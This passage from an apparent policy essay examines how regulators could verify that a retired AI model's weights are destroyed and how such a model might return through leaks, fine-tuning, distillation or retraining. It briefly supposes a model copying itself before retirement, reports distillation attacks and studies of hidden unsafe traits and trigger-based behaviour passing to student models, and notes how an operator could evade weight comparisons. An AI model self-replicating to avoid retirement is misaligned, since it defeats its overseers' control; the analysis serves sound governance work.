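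Inspectors can search disks for files with known hashes, compare purchase records with the machines in the building, and interview the engineers who ran the model. The hash search would miss an altered or encrypted copy, so inspectors should also ask the operator to explain any large file they can't read. Surprise visits help because someone could carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. But an inspector with this much access might also see the operator's current models and customers' data. Harack and colleagues describe this conflict between transparency and security as a central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

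Some FTC privacy orders already require outside assessments. The law firm Alston & Bird describes one that gave an education-technology company 90 days to delete data and required outside security assessments at the start and then every two years for ten years. Those assessments concern data security, but a retirement agreement could require assessors to look for surviving weights on the same schedule.

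Employees may know about a copy that no inspector would find, and a reward gives them a reason to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. Suppose five people know about a hidden copy and each has a 5% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it within five years is 72%. If only one person knows, the chance is 23%. A reward tied to the fine works only if the regulator can impose one, which the FTC couldn't do in the OkCupid case.

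If the operator brings the model back under another name, outsiders may recognise its answers. Before the retirement, an auditor could collect prompts to which the model often gives a distinctive reply. Suppose it gives that reply 60% of the time, while other models do so 5% of the time. On 20 independent prompts, the retired model would give at least six distinctive replies 99.8% of the time, and another model would do so about 0.03% of the time. Further training could change the replies, and a different model trained on the retired one's output might imitate them. The auditor would also need access to the suspected model, so this method can't detect one that only the operator's staff use.

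### How much each piece of evidence adds

A simple calculation shows how much a signature should change an outsider's mind. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a regulator starts out 90% confident that all copies are gone. An operator that has deleted everything will always sign a statement, and one that is hiding a copy will sign 80% of the time. After receiving the signature, the regulator's confidence should be

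0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.9 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 92%

The signature adds only two percentage points because a dishonest operator is almost as willing to sign as an honest one. Now suppose an inspection would find half of all hidden copies, and it finds nothing. The confidence becomes

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 96%

A signature is worth more if lying is riskier. If the threat of prison meant that only 20% of dishonest operators would sign, the signature alone would raise the regulator's confidence from 90% to 98%, more than the weaker signature and the inspection together. If every dishonest operator would sign, the signature wouldn't raise the regulator's confidence at all.

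Penalties for lying don't help with copies the operator has forgotten. Suppose the initial 10% doubt is a 7% chance of a forgotten copy and a 3% chance of a hidden one. An operator that has forgotten a copy will always sign, so the signature raises confidence only from 90% to about 90.5%. For this kind of mistake, an inventory or inspection is much more useful than the threat of a perjury charge.

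The result also depends on the starting figure. A rival government that begins at 50% would reach only 56% after the original signature and 71% after the inspection. To reach 99%, even the regulator that began at 90% would need an inspection that finds about 89% of hidden copies. Four inspections that each find half would also be enough, but only if they were independent. All four would probably miss a copy on a disk in an employee's home, for example.

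An inspection can also deter an operator from keeping a copy. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of detection would raise the expected cost of reversal to $51 million, against a gain of $20 million. If the operator knew this in advance, the regulator could reasonably start above 90%.

The confidence a regulator needs depends on what a hidden copy could do. Harack and colleagues note that countries spent decades working out how to verify a chemical weapons ban before they agreed to one. They accepted a biological weapons ban without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A regulator might likewise accept 96% confidence for a chatbot that newer models have overtaken, but want far more for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

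## How could a retired model return after its weights are gone?

Even if a perfect search of the operator's machines found no copies, a retired model could return in ways that none of the five devices prevents. An outsider with a copy of the weights could run the same model again. Someone could also build a close relative from the model's weights or answers, or train a new model that only matches its abilities.

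### Copies in other hands

A developer can quickly lose control of a model, as Meta did with LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the language model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but many people already had the files, and destroying a key at Meta would not have affected their copies.

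A leaked or stolen copy of the weights is the same model. If an operator publishes a hash so that inspectors can check its sealed weights, anyone buying a stolen copy, who could even be the operator, can use the same hash to confirm that the copy matches the original.

The operator can require partners that host the model to delete their copies and sign a statement that they have done so, but that statement has the same weaknesses as the operator's own.

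Once a developer has released weights openly, it can't recall them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download in August 2025, so it can stop supporting the model but can't retire it. Other companies run open models for paying customers without the developer's servers. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 running at Fireworks and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 running at Together.

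A model might also copy itself elsewhere before it is retired, although the UK AI Security Institute cautions that success in its simplified replication tests doesn't mean a model could do this in the real world.

### Versions made from the weights

Operators often make derivative models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer leaves each original table of weights, W₀, unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

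W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a table with r columns, A is a table with r rows, and α scales the correction. If W₀ has 8,192 rows and columns and r is 8, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% of the 67 million in W₀.

An operator that stores only the correction can't use it once the original weights, W₀, are gone. But many operators add the correction to W₀ and store the result, W, which is a complete working model. Anyone who has both W and the correction can subtract the correction from W to recover W₀, apart from rounding errors.

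Merging can also let an operator recover a retired model's weights. It combines the weights of two models of the same design, often by averaging them. If the operator merges weights X and Y into M = (X + Y)/2, then deletes X but keeps M and Y, it can compute X = 2M − Y.

A retired model could return as a compressed copy. Storing a trillion weights at four bits each instead of sixteen shrinks the file from 2 TB to 0.5 TB. Nobody can restore the discarded digits, but the compressed model usually answers much as the original did, so most users would regard it as the retired model.

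OpenAI's retirement schedule covers some derivatives of its models. In a May 2026 update to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company said customers' fine-tuned models would remain available until it deprecated their base models. This limits how long customers can use them, but doesn't commit OpenAI to deleting the files. The schedule also doesn't require OpenAI to give up versions it made for its own use, which a binding retirement would have to cover.

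### Models trained on its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, and the answers can outlast them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Destroying Claude's weights wouldn't delete those exchanges. Anthropic also notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, so an operator's current products may already derive much of their ability from a model it is about to retire.

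Some users have tried to rebuild GPT-4o this way. *Keep4o* is a kit for fine-tuning another model on a user's exported ChatGPT conversations to copy GPT-4o's tone, refusal habits and way of structuring answers. In *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch*, a user describes training Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 16,050 conversations to bring back a GPT-4o companion called Luca. The user writes that "He came back 100%", but this is one person's impression, and the conversations could at best teach Gemma how GPT-4o behaved with that person.

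Controlled experiments suggest that a student model can learn more from a teacher model's answers than their subject matter. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B. In tests that set a business goal against a risk to people, one version avoided the harmful choice 24.9% of the time and the other 56.3%. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which were unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models on the versions' correct answers.

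The students picked up much of their teachers' tendency to avoid or choose harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful choice 31.0% of the time after learning from the first teacher and 58.7% after learning from the second. That gap of 27.7 percentage points is close to the teachers' own gap of 31.4 points. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the gap was 23.5 points. Tang and Yen then gave the students two kinds of safety training. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers made them less cautious. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more cautious but didn't remove the gap between them.

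The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used Mistral models as teachers, and Granite's students hardly differed. The choice of teacher also didn't consistently change how often students refused harmful requests.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports similar results for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Even with filtered training data, unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points above a comparison group in another. The results varied widely between training runs.

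Some of this transfer also appears to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied teacher models that passed on a preference, such as a love of cats, using only lists of numbers. The student picked up the preference at some sizes of LoRA correction, but not at others or when the researchers trained all its weights. The preference also usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. These results are a good reason to doubt that any stray output can carry a model's character. They matter less for someone deliberately copying a retired model, who would collect answers that show the behaviour they want.

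Rare behaviour seems harder to copy. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger, which they did at least 99% of the time. Student models trained on the teachers' text, which contained no examples of this behaviour, refused at most 3% of the time. But when students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word, one of them refused 85.5% of the time. An operator can record those probabilities before it retires a model, so it can make a more faithful copy than outsiders, who often get only the text.

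In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, only part of a teacher model's knowledge transferred to a model trained on its answers. One teacher scored 56.6% on a set of hard science questions after training on similar ones. The same base model improved from 24.2% to 27.3% when trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts. That is about a tenth of the teacher's advantage, though someone deliberately copying a model would ask it science questions, which might transfer more.

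### When is a successor the same model?

An operator could retire model A and later release model B, which answers in much the same way. Whether this counts as a reversal depends on what the retirement agreement forbids.

If the agreement forbids reusing A's weights, an inspector can compare them with B's. A's weights should be gone by then, so the inspector needs a sample saved before deletion. A million weights chosen at random from a trillion would take up about 2 MB, far too little to run the model. If A and B come from separate training runs, the correlation between their weights at the sampled positions should almost always be within 0.003 of zero. If B is a lightly fine-tuned copy of A, it should be close to 1. The operator could defeat this test by reordering the units inside B, which moves the weights without changing B's outputs, so the inspector would also need a comparison that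 ignores the order of the units.

If the agreement also forbids training on A's answers, comparing weights isn't enough, because a student can have a completely different design. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence, since other companies' models may have learned from A. Asking B what it is could mislead the inspector. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a Qwen model to identify as GPT, excluded all such names from its output, and trained a Gemma model on the result. With the largest amount of data, Gemma ranked GPT first when tested on its own identity. The inspector would therefore need to see the records of B's training.

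A ban on training with A's answers also needs limits. A popular model's text ends up all over the web, so a rule against using any of it would make almost every later model a derivative. The FTC's deletion orders have the same problem when they cover any model built even partly from unlawful data. A more practical rule would forbid the operator from training on the answers from A that it has stored, and require it to delete those answers along with the weights.

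### Training it again

An operator that erases the weights but keeps the training data, code and logs can train the model again. The cost depends on what it kept. If it also saved a checkpoint from 95% of the way through a $100 million run, finishing the run would cost about $5 million and produce something very close to the original.

Without a checkpoint, it would have to start from the beginning, but it could use newer methods that need less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this requirement falls. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F, by

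C = k log F + b

The number k measures how much extra computing raises the score. The researchers estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in a consistent way, and got an average of 0.168. The number b measures the quality of the methods and data, and it rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To keep C the same, the amount of computing can therefore fall each year by a factor of

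e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k, which differed between the Llama families. The full range is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives higher figures. It tracks the least computing that any model had needed to reach each of several scores, and finds that this fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 with a different weighting. The post also cites an older estimate of a factor of three a year, based on the first stage of training for models from 2012 to 2023. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

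The table applies these rates to a run that originally cost $100 million, after a three-year wait, with the price of computing held constant.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | $100 million |
| 3× | Older estimate cited by MIRI | $3.7 million |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | $460,000 |
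| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | $100,000 |
| 16× | MIRI's median | $24,000 |
| 50× | Top of Ho and colleagues' range | $800 |

There are good reasons to doubt the lower rows. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that its rates for different scores are too far apart to trust. In the post's main results, they range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Newer models may also do well partly because developers have tuned them to the benchmarks, and some use less computing in training but more each time they answer. Still, the commenter forecast that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year, and the post's author thought that quite likely.

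Gains measured on large training runs may shrink on small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern design was 26 times as efficient as an older one at one amount of computing, but only 6.3 times as efficient at a thirtieth of that amount. Three years of gains might therefore not multiply as the table assumes. The figures also leave out salaries and failed experiments. An operator that kept the old model's answers could train on them, though. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that retained 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing.

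Even the slowest nonzero rate of improvement in the table would eventually undermine a lock. In the running example, reversal is worth $20 million (V) and the expected penalty is $10 million (qL), so by the inequality V > c + qL, the technical cost c has to stay above $10 million to deter reversal. The cost of retraining falls below that after about 25 months at a threefold yearly gain, 15 months at sixfold and 10 months at sixteenfold. The value of the old model will usually have fallen by then as well. But if the agreement doesn't forbid retraining, no penalty applies and the lock fails even sooner.

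Retraining wouldn't produce the same model. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a particular order, and both affect the final weights. Even with the same starting numbers and the same order, rounding can make two runs diverge. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in different orders, and each training step builds on the one before, so tiny differences can grow.

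With carefully controlled software and the same type of hardware, an operator might reproduce the original training run exactly, but it would have to use the original methods and pay for the original amount of computing. A cheaper run with newer methods produces a different model with similar scores. That is little help to an operator that wants the old model's personality back, but it may be enough for one that wants a particular ability.

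### Equal models from other developers

The operator may not need to train anything if an existing open model is capable enough to replace the retired one. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

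The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. But its private tests may exaggerate the lag, because some outside hosts run open models badly. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, puts the lag on Epoch's index at three to seven months since early 2025, and notes that the index tests coding models with simple tools instead of the tools their developers trained them to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, as of October 2026, for cyber abilities, which matter more for a dangerous model.

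OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after its release. In April, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 for anyone to download. It scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, although the margins of error overlap. The eight months between the two releases is short compared with the time most models spend in service.

A similar score doesn't make two models interchangeable. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, people who missed its manner still wanted it, even though OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had been free to download for six months and scores well above it on the index (140.8, against 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o).

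### What binding one file can achieve

A device that covers only one weights file is therefore most useful against the kind of reversal OpenAI made in 2025, when customers wanted a particular model back. If every copy and close derivative were gone, the company could offer an imitation trained on the old model's ordinary answers, but customers would probably notice the difference. The imitation would also lack any hidden flaw in the old weights that wasn't passed on through that training.

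Destroying a model with a dangerous ability mainly gives defenders time to prepare, such as by fixing vulnerable software. If a developer discovered the danger on the day of release and destroyed the model at once, the four-to-eight-month lag suggests defenders might have about that long before an open model had the same ability. If the developer waited 18 months, an open equivalent would probably already exist.

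An agreement to keep a retired model's abilities out of use would have to limit which models the operator may train or run, regardless of their names or origins. That is a much larger concession than retiring one model. Operators usually retire a model because they have a more capable one, and a limit set at the old model's abilities would rule out its replacement too.
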